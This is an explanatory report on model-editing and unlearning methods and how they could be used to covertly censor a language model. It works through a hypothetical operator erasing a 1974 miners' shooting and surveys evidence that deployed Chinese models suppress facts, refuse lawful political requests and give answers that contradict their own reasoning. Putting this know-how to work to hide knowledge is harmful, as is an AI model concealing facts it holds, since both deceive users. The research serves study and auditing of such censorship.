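Real keys contain thousands of numbers, so the keys of unrelated subjects overlap much less than they do here. The matrix $C$ also steers the change away from directions that many ordinary keys use. *Position*, a paper on the safety risks of model editing, cites a test on GPT-2 XL in which ROME succeeded on 99.8% of direct questions and 88.1% of rephrased ones.

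### Editing many facts

ROME changes one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT handles a batch by dropping the requirement that each new value be exact. With the new keys and values as the columns of $K^*$ and $V^*$, it minimises

$$\lambda \lVert \Delta K_0 \rVert^2 + \lVert (W + \Delta) K^* - V^* \rVert^2$$

The first term protects old knowledge, the second inserts the new facts, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (layers 4 to 8 in Meta's Llama-3-8B).

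AlphaEdit goes further in protecting old knowledge. It finds the directions that the preserved keys hardly use and confines the change to those, so that $\Delta k$ is close to zero for every preserved key. In the small example, suppose that AlphaEdit has to preserve the key $(0.6, 0.8)$. The change can then act only along the perpendicular direction $(0.8, -0.6)$. If the Space Needle must still return exactly $(0, 1)$, the result is

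$$W_{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 1 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second landmark is preserved, since $(0.6, 0.8)$ again returns itself. However, $(0, 1)$, whose output ROME had not changed, now returns $(0.75, 0.25)$. Real layers have far more unused directions than this two-dimensional one, but the protection still covers only what the sample of preserved keys represents.

*Trained editors* replace the formula with a second neural network. In MEND, this network learns to convert an ordinary fine-tuning gradient into a small, localised change to the model's weights. The operator has to train the editor network first, but each edit then takes very little time.

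*External-memory editors* leave the original weights unchanged. WISE keeps edited knowledge in a "side memory" and consults it when a question seems to concern an edited fact. *MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) adds a second matrix, initially all zeros, to one layer. Each edit changes only a few of its columns, chosen by the prompt's activity pattern. A new question activates those columns only if it produces a similar pattern, so a question unrelated to any edit bypasses the matrix. LightEdit, the method in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, stores new facts as text and inserts the relevant ones into the prompt. It also lowers the probability of the old answer's first token, which makes the model less likely to give that answer.

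These memories are less convenient for an operator hiding a change in an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model also needs the extra component. *Position* points out that ROME and MEMIT add no weights and do not slow the model down.

### Editing an answer into a refusal

An edit can replace a fact with a statement of ignorance instead of a false fact, which turns an editing method into an unlearning method. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 40 questions about real authors and world facts that Llama-2-7B had learned in pre-training, and measured how much of the correct answer still appeared in the model's replies. Gradient difference scored 0.30 on the forget set and 0.62 on the retain set. AlphaEdit did better on both, with 0.08 and 0.69. WISE forgot about as much as gradient difference but kept more, scoring 0.28 and 0.76.

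ROME scored close to zero on both sets, which means it had broken the model. To fix this, Li and colleagues joined several questions together and edited them as one, since many questions can share the answer "I don't know". ROME and MEMIT then outperformed the unlearning methods.

Editing did less well on knowledge that the researchers had recently added by fine-tuning. On invented contracts that Llama-2-7B had learned this way, AlphaEdit's retain score fell to 0.25, compared with 0.80 for gradient difference. Hossain and Kagal also tested editing on fine-tuned knowledge, and their results were mixed too. When they used ROME to replace every answer in the forget set with the word "dummy", the model passed the statistical test that the unlearning methods had failed, but its general usefulness dropped from 0.614 to 0.153. WISE kept the model useful but removed very little of the targeted knowledge.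 This is weak evidence about WISE itself, because the version they used did not apply its edits while the model was generating text.

A censor would mostly target history that a model learned in pre-training, so Li and colleagues' more favourable results are probably the better guide to a small covert edit. But those results come from only 40 questions. Hossain and Kagal's experiment involved about ten times as many, and ROME works poorly over long series of edits.

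### Time, hardware and labour

Changing a model takes seconds or minutes once the preparation is done. In *Teaching large language models to "forget" unwanted content*, IBM reports that one of its teams reduced a Llama model's toxicity score from 15.4% to 4.8% in 224 seconds, without hurting its accuracy on other tasks. IBM does not name the hardware, and the run changed a general behavior rather than a fact. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed several methods for editing individual facts in Llama-3-8B, including StableEdit, their own method for long series of edits.

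| Task | Model | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten edits with MEND, already trained | Llama-7B | Under 7 seconds | *Position* |
| Ten edits with MEMIT | Llama-7B | Almost 170 seconds | *Position* |
| One edit with MEMIT | Llama-3-8B | 8.7 seconds | Gupta and colleagues |
| One edit with AlphaEdit | Llama-3-8B | 6.0 seconds | Ma and colleagues |
| One edit with StableEdit | Llama-3-8B | 0.1 seconds | Ma and colleagues |
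| Reducing toxicity | A Llama model | 224 seconds | IBM |
| Unlearning 400 questions and answers | Llama-2-7B | About 20 minutes on two H200 chips | Chen and colleagues |

These experiments ran on different hardware, so only times from the same source are comparable. *Position* does not name the hardware it used, and the time for MEND excludes the time needed to train it. At the speed Ma and colleagues measured, StableEdit could make 500,000 edits in about 14 hours.

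Unlearning takes little computing compared with pre-training, but it can take more than fine-tuning. In the run by Chen and colleagues, fine-tuning the model on the whole set of questions and answers took about 20 minutes on one Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip. Unlearning a tenth of the set used twice as much computing.

Unlearning in Llama-2-7B took two chips 20 minutes, or two-thirds of a chip-hour. At the low end of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training a leading system would take 10,000 chips three weeks, or about five million chip-hours. Unlearning would take more computing in a leading system, which is much larger than Llama-2-7B. Even if it took a hundred times as much, pre-training would still need about 75,000 times more computing than unlearning.

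The table leaves out the human work, which may cost more than the computing. Someone has to decide what the model should forget, write questions that bring it up, and choose the new answers. Hossain and Kagal needed a new answer for every question in their forget set. They tried three kinds: the word "dummy", a wrong answer, and an evasive answer that GPT-4 wrote. With the wrong and evasive answers, ROME damaged the model so badly that it produced no reply to many questions, and changing the settings did not help. An operator would have to test the model to find such failures.

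Testing has to cover other wordings of each question, related facts that should stay the same and the model's general abilities. Much of this is easy to automate. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, built WikiBigEdit, a set of more than 500,000 questions and answers, by comparing successive versions of the public database Wikidata. Language models wrote the questions and reworded them, sometimes in the voice of a character such as a detective or a pirate. The same software produced questions about similar facts that should not change. An operator could generate tests for the miners' shooting in much the same way, though a person would still have to decide which parts of the strike's history the model should keep.

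### Facts that follow from an edited one

If the Space Needle were in Paris, it would also be in France and visitors could pay for tickets in euros, but editing the first fact in a model rarely changes the others consistently. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* reports results on RIPE, a benchmark for the effects of an edit on related facts. AlphaEdit scored 98% for reliability, which measures success on the edited fact itself, but only 48% for generalization and 29% for locality.

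Questions that combine two edited facts are harder still. For example, WikiBigEdit pairs the fact that the podcast is named after the iPod with the fact that Apple makes the iPod. The model must then name the maker of the device that gave the podcast its name, in a question that doesn't mention the iPod. After Ma and colleagues used StableEdit to make about 20,000 edits to Mistral-7B, the model scored 79% on the edited facts and 37% on questions that combined them.

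Supplying the new facts as text does not solve the problem. Thede and colleagues stored them in a database and gave the model the two most relevant entries for each question. The search found both necessary facts only 10% of the time. Even when it did, the model answered hardly better than with only one.

This adds work or risk to a covert edit. If the shooting led to a public inquiry and a minister's resignation, an operator that edits only the account of the strike may get answers in which the strike ended peacefully but an inquiry still investigated the deaths. To make the story consistent, the operator would have to find and edit each consequence separately.

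### Thousands of edits

Side effects accumulate with more edits. Gupta and colleagues report that ROME and MEMIT ruin a model's general abilities within a few hundred successive edits, while AlphaEdit preserves them for about 3,000.

One problem is overfitting. An unedited Llama-3-8B assigns an average probability of 0.49 to the facts it recalls. The average is 0.75 for new facts inserted with AlphaEdit and 0.99 for those inserted with a version of ROME that edits in batches. The search for a target value continues long after the new answer has become the most likely one.

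The other cause is growth in the edited matrices. In the small example above, one value grew from length 1 to length 1.4. Over thousands of edits, MEMIT increased the overall size of the matrices it edited in Llama-3-8B more than tenfold, and AlphaEdit doubled it. Larger matrices produce larger outputs, so the edited layers outweigh the others. This helps the new facts appear in answers but weakens everything that depends on the other layers.

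ENCORE, a method from Gupta and colleagues, addresses both causes. It stops searching for a target value as soon as the new answer is the most likely one, and it adds a penalty for growth in the matrix. With these changes, Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 successive edits without loss of general performance. ENCORE is also 61% faster than MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, partly because it stops the search sooner.

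Other repairs have raised the limit further. Wang and colleagues reached 15,000 edits with MEMOIR by giving each edit its own few columns. Ma and colleagues studied *lifelong normalization*, a technique used by several recent editors. The software keeps a running average of the gradients from all edits so far, subtracts it from each new gradient and rescales the result. This removes the part that all edits share, which would otherwise build up, and leaves mainly what is specific to the new fact. StableEdit, which uses a stronger form of the technique, still scored 72% on the edited facts after 500,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, whereas the older MEMIT had fallen below 1% by 20,000.

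Editing may still not be the best way to make changes on that scale. Thede and colleagues compared methods on five models with seven or eight billion weights, using the WikiBigEdit questions. ROME and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred updates, and WISE fell back to the accuracy of the unedited model within 10,000. Retrieval from a database of the new facts had almost perfect accuracy on the updates themselves and 79% on rephrased questions, although it took up to twice as long to answer. Continued fine-tuning also beat the editing methods. It held up best when the researchers trained a small set of additional weights on each batch of facts and merged it with the sets from earlier batches.

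That comparison predates StableEdit. Ma and colleagues tested StableEdit on the same benchmark but did not compare it with retrieval, so it is unclear whether the newest editors now perform as well as retrieval.

The scaling limits matter less for selective censorship than for general updating. The Chinese databases removed 63 articles from two journals. Even if hiding the contents of each article took 20 edits, the total would be 1,260, which is too many for ROME or MEMIT but well within the range of ENCORE, MEMOIR and StableEdit. An operator that wanted to rewrite a country's entire modern history would need far more edits, and would probably do better to fine-tune the model on a large body of rewritten text.

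### Larger models

Most of these experiments used models with six to eight billion weights, which are small by the standards of 2026. Leading models also use a different design, called *mixture-of-experts*, in which each feed-forward step consists of many parallel networks, called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to a few of them. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) explains that this complicates editing because a layer contains many memory matrices instead of one, and the router combines them differently for each token.

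Gu and colleagues tested editing on two such models, Qwen3-30B-A3B from the Chinese company Alibaba and gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI. The Qwen model has about 30 billion weights and sends each token to 8 of its 128 experts. Applying the usual formula to all the experts at once would require solving a very large system of equations, so Gu and colleagues adjusted one expert at a time while holding the others fixed, and went through the relevant experts several times.

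Editing one layer can also change which experts the later routers select, which can disturb answers unrelated to the edit. To prevent this, Gu and colleagues, like AlphaEdit, restrict each change to directions that the model hardly uses when it processes text the edit should not affect. After 1,000 edits to the Qwen model, the experts selected for unedited facts overlapped with the original selection by 87% to 90%, compared with 25% to 31% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts.

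On a benchmark of deliberately false facts, the edits to the Qwen model succeeded on 99% of direct questions and 94% of rephrased ones, while the score for unrelated facts fell only from 84% to 81%. On gpt-oss-20b, the edits succeeded on 96% of direct questions but only 44% of rephrased ones, so if a user worded the question differently, the edit would have failed more often than not.

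## Whether removed knowledge is gone or only hidden

Suppose users repeatedly ask a model about the 1974 miners' strike and its answers never mention the shooting. This shows that the model does not output the information. A stronger claim is that nobody can easily get the model to output it, whether by rephrasing the question or adjusting the model. The strongest claim is that the weights do not contain the information. Only this last case is *removal*. If the weights still contain the information but the model does not output it, the operator has achieved *suppression*.

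Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal exactly. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Call the answer $Y$. Because $Y$ affects the training text, it also affects the trained weights $\theta$. An unlearning procedure $U$ has removed the answer if

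$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is *mutual information*, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Imagine that the soldiers had shot forty-one miners instead of forty, and that the newspapers had reported it. The original weights would have come out slightly different. After true removal, nobody could tell from the weights which number the newspapers had printed.

Computing this for a large model is impractical, since it would mean training the model many times on different versions of history. Researchers instead try to recover the information, and if they succeed, it was only hidden.

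### Why silence is poor evidence of removal

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that researchers and lawmakers often treat removal and suppression as interchangeable. Retraining without the data removes it, but most unlearning methods for language models only make certain outputs less likely, without guaranteeing that the model can't produce them. They write that "models are not equivalent to their outputs". A model that stops producing some information may still contain it, and a model retrained without that information may still produce it by generalizing from other data.

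A model may retain information that it does not reveal. It may also infer information that was not in its training data. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a model retrained without one person's data. If a user supplies that person's address and demographic details, the model may combine them with patterns from similar people and reveal something true about the person's health. Similarly, a model trained without any account of the miners' shooting might infer that people had died if its training data mentioned that an inquiry followed the strike and a minister resigned. To prevent this, the operator would have to delete more of the surrounding history, and it is unclear how much would be enough.

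Suppression has a different weakness. An output filter has to recognise accounts of the shooting to block them, so the service as a whole still contains information about it.

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) identifies a second confusion, about what the forget set represents. *Untraining* reverses the effect of particular examples. Its target is the model that training without the forget set $D_f$ would have produced, $A(D \setminus D_f)$, which is the usual definition of exact unlearning. The paper reserves *unlearning* for removing the whole concept that the examples represent. If $D_{\text{full}}$ contains every example of that concept in the training data, the target is $A(D \setminus D_{\text{full}})$.

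They illustrate the difference between untraining and unlearning with a dataset of shapes. The forget set contains two circles and a star, and the rest of the data contains many circles but few stars. After perfect untraining, the model no longer recognises the star but still recognises both circles, because it can learn about circles from the rest of the data. After unlearning, it recognises neither shape.

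An operator could make the same mistake with the miners. If a hundred articles describe the shooting and the forget set contains five, perfect untraining may leave the model's knowledge of the shooting almost unchanged, because the model can learn the story from the other ninety-five. The untraining would still pass a test of whether the five articles were in the training data.

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the existing terms "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning" leave it unclear whether they refer to the procedure or the result, since deleting a few documents may have no effect or may remove a whole concept. Their own definition defines the goal precisely but is hard to apply, and they concede that in practice nobody may be able to list every example of a concept.

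### Retraining a model to see what returns

To test whether unlearning removes facts or only hides them, Deeb and Roger made Llama-3-8B unlearn sets of 785 facts, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. They then fine-tuned it on 628 of these facts and tested it on the other 157. The year of one event does not reveal the year of another, so the fine-tuning could not teach the model the held-out answers and could only undo a general tendency to withhold them.

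They measured recovery by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts by that of the original model after the same fine-tuning. For knowledge from pre-training, the result was at least 88% with all three methods they tried: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. These figures come from runs in which unlearning reduced accuracy on retained material by at most 5%. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut retained accuracy to 25%, fine-tuning recovered many of the forgotten years.

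By contrast, with gradient difference and training on wrong answers, less than 35% of the accuracy came back for invented birthdays that the researchers had first added by fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) similarly reports that unlearning erased fine-tuned knowledge much faster than knowledge from pre-training in two models that process both images and text. Benchmarks of invented facts, such as TOFU, may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be on real history.

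Deeb and Roger's test can show that a model still holds supposedly removed knowledge, but it cannot prove that the knowledge is gone, because retraining on some facts might not bring back others hidden in different parts of the weights. They tried a hard case, in which a model was trained to withhold some invented birthdays while still giving others. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the withheld birthdays to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. The test also needs other facts that were unlearned in the same way, and an outsider investigating a single covert edit might have none.

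Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, studied how the outcome depends on the strength of unlearning. They made Yi-6B, an open-weight model with six billion weights, unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code, then briefly fine-tuned it. The table shows its percentage accuracy before unlearning, after unlearning and after fine-tuning.

| Unlearning method | Material for the second fine-tuning | Forget set | Retain set |
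|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, small steps | The forget set | 78.9 → 9.1 → 80.0 | 65.5 → 6.2 → 65.0 |
| Gradient ascent, large steps | The forget set | 78.9 → 0.0 → 2.1 | 65.5 → 0.0 → 1.8 |
| Changes to selected weights | Some retained material | 78.9 → 37.8 → 46.9 | 65.5 → 55.9 → 58.3 |
| Changes to selected weights, larger steps | Unrelated material | 78.9 → 27.8 → 31.5 | 65.5 → 51.4 → 53.5 |

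The model seemed to have lost nearly everything after training with small steps, but it recovered completely. Large steps made the loss permanent but ruined the model. The last two rows come closest to permanent, targeted forgetting, but they are also the easiest tests to pass because the second fine-tuning did not use the forgotten material. The model also lost 10 to 14 points on what it should have kept.

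Fine-tuning on the forget set can reteach material as well as uncover it, so the first row is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than Deeb and Roger's result. However, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance in the main experiments. The model's internal activity also suggests that the knowledge survived. Xu, Yue and colleagues measured how far that activity had drifted from the original. The average distance was about 12 after small steps, compared with 133 after large ones. A slight change to the weights near the end of the model can drastically alter its answers while leaving the earlier layers almost intact.

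*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes much the same pattern across six methods, which tended either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to cause broad damage.

### How deep a change goes

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes a newer way to test for the knowledge inside the model without retraining it. The test uses three versions of a model: the full model, which learned everything; the retain model, which never saw the forget set; and the unlearned model. *Activation patching* means running one model while replacing part of its internal activity with activity from another.

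They first run the full model on a question from the forget set and overwrite one layer's activity with the retain model's. The log-probability of the correct answer falls by some amount $\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}$, which indicates how much knowledge of the answer the full model has at layer $l$ and the retain model lacks. They then repeat the step with the unlearned model's activity and get a fall of $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$. If unlearning has erased the knowledge, the two falls should be about equal. If the knowledge is still there, the later layers of the full model can read it and the second fall is small. The depth score is a weighted average of the ratios:

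$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}} \, r_l}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}}}, \qquad r_l = \frac{\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}}{\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}}$$

Each ratio $r_l$ is limited to between 0 and 1, and the sum leaves out layers where the first fall is negligible. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means it is as absent as in the retain model.

In one example, the correct answer was "historical fiction" and the researchers had trained the model to say it didn't know. At layer 11 the two falls were 0.838 and 0.088, so the ratio was about 0.1. The score over all layers was 0.21. An older technique, which translates each layer's activity directly into words, gave a score of 0.80 for the same example, which would have suggested that most of the knowledge was gone.

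Another model trained to say "I don't know" averaged 0.08. It scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on names, titles and other details, so it had learned a new reply and kept almost all the facts. Other methods removed more of the knowledge. In the versions that did best on standard tests, gradient difference scored 0.52, NPO 0.62 and RMU 0.67. A method that trains the model to give plausible alternative answers reached 0.82. A threshold of 0.77 best separated models that had seen the forget set from models that had not.

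These scores probably overstate how well the methods work, because the experiments used a small model, with one billion weights, that had learned about TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning. The test also requires a copy of the model from before the change, which an outsider may not have.

The effect of a targeted edit can also depend on how a question is split into tokens. Baser and colleagues found that when they split the same question differently, models gave the answer from before the edit or unlearning 38.6% of the time on average. They left out methods based on fine-tuning, which suppress the old answer more consistently but do more damage to related knowledge.

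### Chinese models that know more than they say

The experiments so far used models that researchers had altered themselves. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) instead studied models whose developers had trained them to censor. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often give false answers to questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. They occasionally answer the same questions correctly, which they could hardly do if the facts were missing from their weights.

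The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and kept 90 for the main test. To decide what a complete answer would include, they collected more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored OpenAI model and checked them with a Google model. For a question about how people in China commemorate Tiananmen, the facts included candles and the image of "Tank Man", the protester who stood in front of a column of tanks. They asked each censored model every question ten times and counted the facts it stated correctly more often than it contradicted.

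The most striking result came from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the smaller of the two main models. Its answers originally included 26% of the facts, and 73% after the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of general honesty. None of the examples concerned the censored topics, such as the events of 1989, so the model must already have contained the additional facts.

Several methods that left the weights unchanged also made the answers more honest. One was to present a question as ordinary text to continue, without the usual chat format. Another was to put examples of truthful answers on other subjects before the question. Even a series of unrelated chat exchanges helped, which suggests that some methods worked by disrupting the habit of concealment rather than by encouraging honesty. But having the model continue the user's side of the conversation, which had exposed hidden knowledge in earlier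 research, mostly produced more censored answers.

The two best methods that needed no access to the weights also made three much larger Chinese models more truthful: DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. No method eliminated all false answers.

The models could also recognise their own falsehoods. When the researchers told a censored model that another model had written one of its answers, and asked whether the answer was accurate, it judged almost as well as the uncensored OpenAI model. Censorship had changed what the models said about these subjects much more than their ability to tell true statements from false.

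This is the best evidence that political censorship in deployed models can be suppression rather than removal, but the choice of questions favoured that finding. Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that drew a mixture of true and false answers over questions that the models always refused. Their results therefore provide little evidence about events that a model never describes correctly. They also cannot explain why Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking still did not give 27% of the facts. Some of these facts may have remained hidden, and the model may have been too small to have ever contained the rest.

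### How a removed fact returns

Even if an operator removed every trace of the miners' shooting from the weights, the model could still understand an account of it. A user could paste in a newspaper article from 1974, and the model could summarise it and answer questions about it. Bogen and colleagues cite earlier work by Shumailov and colleagues, who call this *ununlearning*.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data without material related to biological threats. The models lacked the knowledge but could use it when a prompt or a search tool supplied it. Adding a method that disrupts a model's internal activity on the unwanted subject gave some protection, but none of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with retrieved documents.

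Pasting in an article helps only a user who already knows what to look for. Web search is a greater threat to a covert edit because a general question about the strike can bring up an article that mentions the shooting. An operator that offers search would also have to control the results or filter the answers the model bases on them.

### When suppression is enough

The effect of suppression depends on who holds the weights. When an operator publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model, examine its internal activity or run it without the chat format, and may find knowledge that the operator failed to remove. If a downloaded model describes the shooting after fine-tuning on unrelated material, and the details match independent sources, the account was probably already in the weights. This does not prove a covert edit, because it doesn't show who caused the model's earlier silence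 or why.

The operator of a hosted model controls all access to it, including whether users can fine-tune it or avoid the chat format. Users could still put truthful examples before a question, since this takes only ordinary text, but the operator can watch for such attempts and filter the results. Most users would never try. Someone who has never heard of the shooting has no reason to suspect that the model contains hidden information about it.

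Deeb and Roger point out that safety may only require making dangerous information hard enough to reach, even if it stays in the weights. The same is true of censorship. An operator that wants to keep ordinary users of a hosted model from learning about the shooting can suppress the knowledge and avoid the damage that deeper unlearning tends to cause. Removal matters more if the operator plans to release the weights or fears a leak.

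### Keeping the information out from the start

Such an operator might do better to filter the training data, so that the model never learns the information. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. Their filter first searched each document for terms on a blocklist. In one version, a small classifier then decided whether to exclude documents that contained at least two of the terms. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training and did not measurably harm unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on the missing material, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

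Experiments with medical knowledge also favour filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared it with RMU in models of up to 1.8 billion weights. In the largest, making up for the removal of individual medical tokens from the training data took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. Filtering out whole documents was less durable, taking only 1.5 times as many tokens to reverse as RMU.

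In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by suppressing medical knowledge during training. They filtered out the most medical documents, about 20% of the training text. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on the rest, they added one step of gradient ascent on some of the excluded documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical text it took for each model, with about one billion weights, to match an unfiltered one.

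| Treatment | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then RMU after training | 0.15 million |
| Filtering, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

The last figure is 20 times the first, but it is only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion tokens used in pre-training. Filtering alone also looks much weaker here than in the work of O'Brien and colleagues, but they tested answers to specialised questions, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose. Predicting prose probably depends partly on style and vocabulary, which a model can pick up quickly.

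Neither study shows that filtering can erase one historical event. Biology and medicine are broad subjects with a recognisable vocabulary, but a shooting may appear in a single sentence of a memoir or a union newsletter.

If filtering did succeed, outsiders would have nothing to recover. Fine-tuning the model on accounts of the shooting would teach it about the event for the first time, so investigators could not use the result to infer what the operator had done. They could distinguish this model from one trained on newspapers that a government had already censored only if they had the training data or a record of how the developer had filtered it.

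## Documented political censorship in deployed models

Casademunt and colleagues showed that several Chinese models contain facts about the 1989 protests that they usually do not state, but did not identify which part of each system suppressed the facts. In almost all documented cases of political censorship in deployed models, outsiders have been unable to identify the cause, because a filter, a system prompt, post-training and censored training text can all produce the same evasive answer. In most of the exceptions, the operator's software reported a block or the operator admitted to a change.

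### Filters

A filter is the easiest cause to identify. The clearest example comes from *InfoOps Bench*, in which Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media. A refusal could mean that the model recognised propaganda or that it avoided politics in general. To find out which, they also requested posts about 50 uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, and 50 well-founded claims that reflect badly on China's government, such as the army's violent suppression of the Tiananmen protests. They worded each request in four ways and counted how often the model wrote a post that made the claim without weakening it.

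| Model | Developer | Uncontroversial claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | 96% | 41% |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai, China | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, US | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google, US | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, US | 70% | 83% |

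Moonshot's interface rejected 55 of the 200 China-critical requests to Kimi K3 with a content-filter error. Even if Kimi had written a full-strength post for every blocked request, its rate would have risen only from 24% to about 52%, still far below 88%. The rest of the gap must have another cause, such as the weights or a hidden system prompt.

DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 96% to 18%. No such error explains the drop, and Quelle and colleagues say they cannot tell whether training or filtering caused it. Ordinary caution about contentious claims may account for part of it, since GPT-5.6 Sol also dropped by 18 points, but a drop of 78 points is much too large for caution alone to explain. GLM 5.2, also from a Chinese developer, lost only 7 points, so Chinese models do not necessarily avoid these subjects, at least in English, the only language tested.

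### Reasoning that does not match the answer

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* examined an earlier DeepSeek model, R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In February and March 2025, the researchers used DeepSeek's own programming interface to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, an archive of material that Chinese authorities have censored. For comparison, they used 20 topics unrelated to China, including the September 11 attacks and the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics.

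Only 12 of the 646 sensitive topics got no reply. For four of them, the interface returned the error "Content Exists Risk", which suggests a filter, and for the other eight it returned a blank. On another 72 topics (11.1%), R1's reasoning contained words from the topic but its answer contained none of them. Neither problem occurred with the 20 comparison topics or with the sensitive topics about technology and the environment. Rates were highest for topics about the legal system, politics and history.

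The researchers classify the 72 mismatches as censorship. Many of the topics concerned criticism of the government or calls for collective action, which supports that reading. But counting matching words is a crude test, because it would pass an answer that repeats the topic without saying anything of substance and fail one that discusses the topic in other words.

To find out what R1's answers left out, the researchers gave its reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model from the same company, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. In 52 cases on topics about particular events, V3's reply included "transparency" and R1's answer did not. On broader themes, R1 used "innovation", a word common in the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily*, more often than V3 in 49 cases and less often in 17. This evidence is weaker than the mismatches because the words most often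 missing from R1's answers also include "comment", "dimension" and "suggestion", so V3 may sometimes have reviewed the reasoning as if asked for feedback on it.

When a model's reasoning addresses the subject but its answer does not, the model cannot simply be ignorant of the subject. The cause could be post-training or a filter that acts between the reasoning and the answer. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) cites research by Naseh and colleagues, who found similar behaviour in smaller models trained on R1's output. This is some evidence for post-training, because a filter on DeepSeek's servers would not carry over to those models. However, some of them were built on Alibaba's Qwen and may have inherited restrictions from it instead.

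### What Chinese-developed models refuse

The comparison topics in the R1 audit were unrelated to China, so the audit cannot fully separate the effect of a sensitive topic from the effect of mentioning China. For a more precise test, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity. The requests came in sets of three that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. Each set had one request about China, one about a foreign democracy and one about an invented location. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

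| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four from Chinese developers | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four from US developers | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the request named Chinese cities, it refused and directed the user to official channels.

The Chinese-developed models refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion. They refused 65.7% of requests to mobilise people against the government, compared with 41.7% of requests to criticise it. They also refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 23.6% of requests to express support. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors left much criticism alone but removed posts that could mobilise people.

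Liu and colleagues tested whether the four Chinese-developed models could tell criticism from organising by asking them to classify the same requests instead of carrying them out. The three that never refused this task correctly labelled criticism as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time. Refusing to help with a petition withholds assistance rather than information, so it is not quite what this report means by a covert edit. Refusing to write plain criticism comes closer because it suppresses a viewpoint.

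General caution cannot explain these results, because the same model gave different answers when only the place names changed. The comparison between countries of origin is much less reliable. In a separate test, the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points wider for political requests than for other harmful ones. But 17 of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four gave a difference at least that large, and leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini eliminated the original difference.

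Liu and colleagues counted platform blocks as refusals and could not separate the effects of filters from those of training. They did find a smaller gap between China and foreign democracies in two open-weight models, one Chinese and one American, which suggests that some of the restriction is in the weights. The form of the restriction also depended on the language. Chinese-developed models avoided the request without openly refusing it in 23% of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English.

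### Reading intent into answers

Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status in both Chinese and English, and passed an answer only if it acknowledged the island's sovereignty and self-government. DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese but only one in English. Qwen 2.5 72B and Kimi K2.5 each passed one fewer question in English than in Chinese. Ko writes that this suggests deliberate optimisation to spread Beijing's narratives among English speakers.

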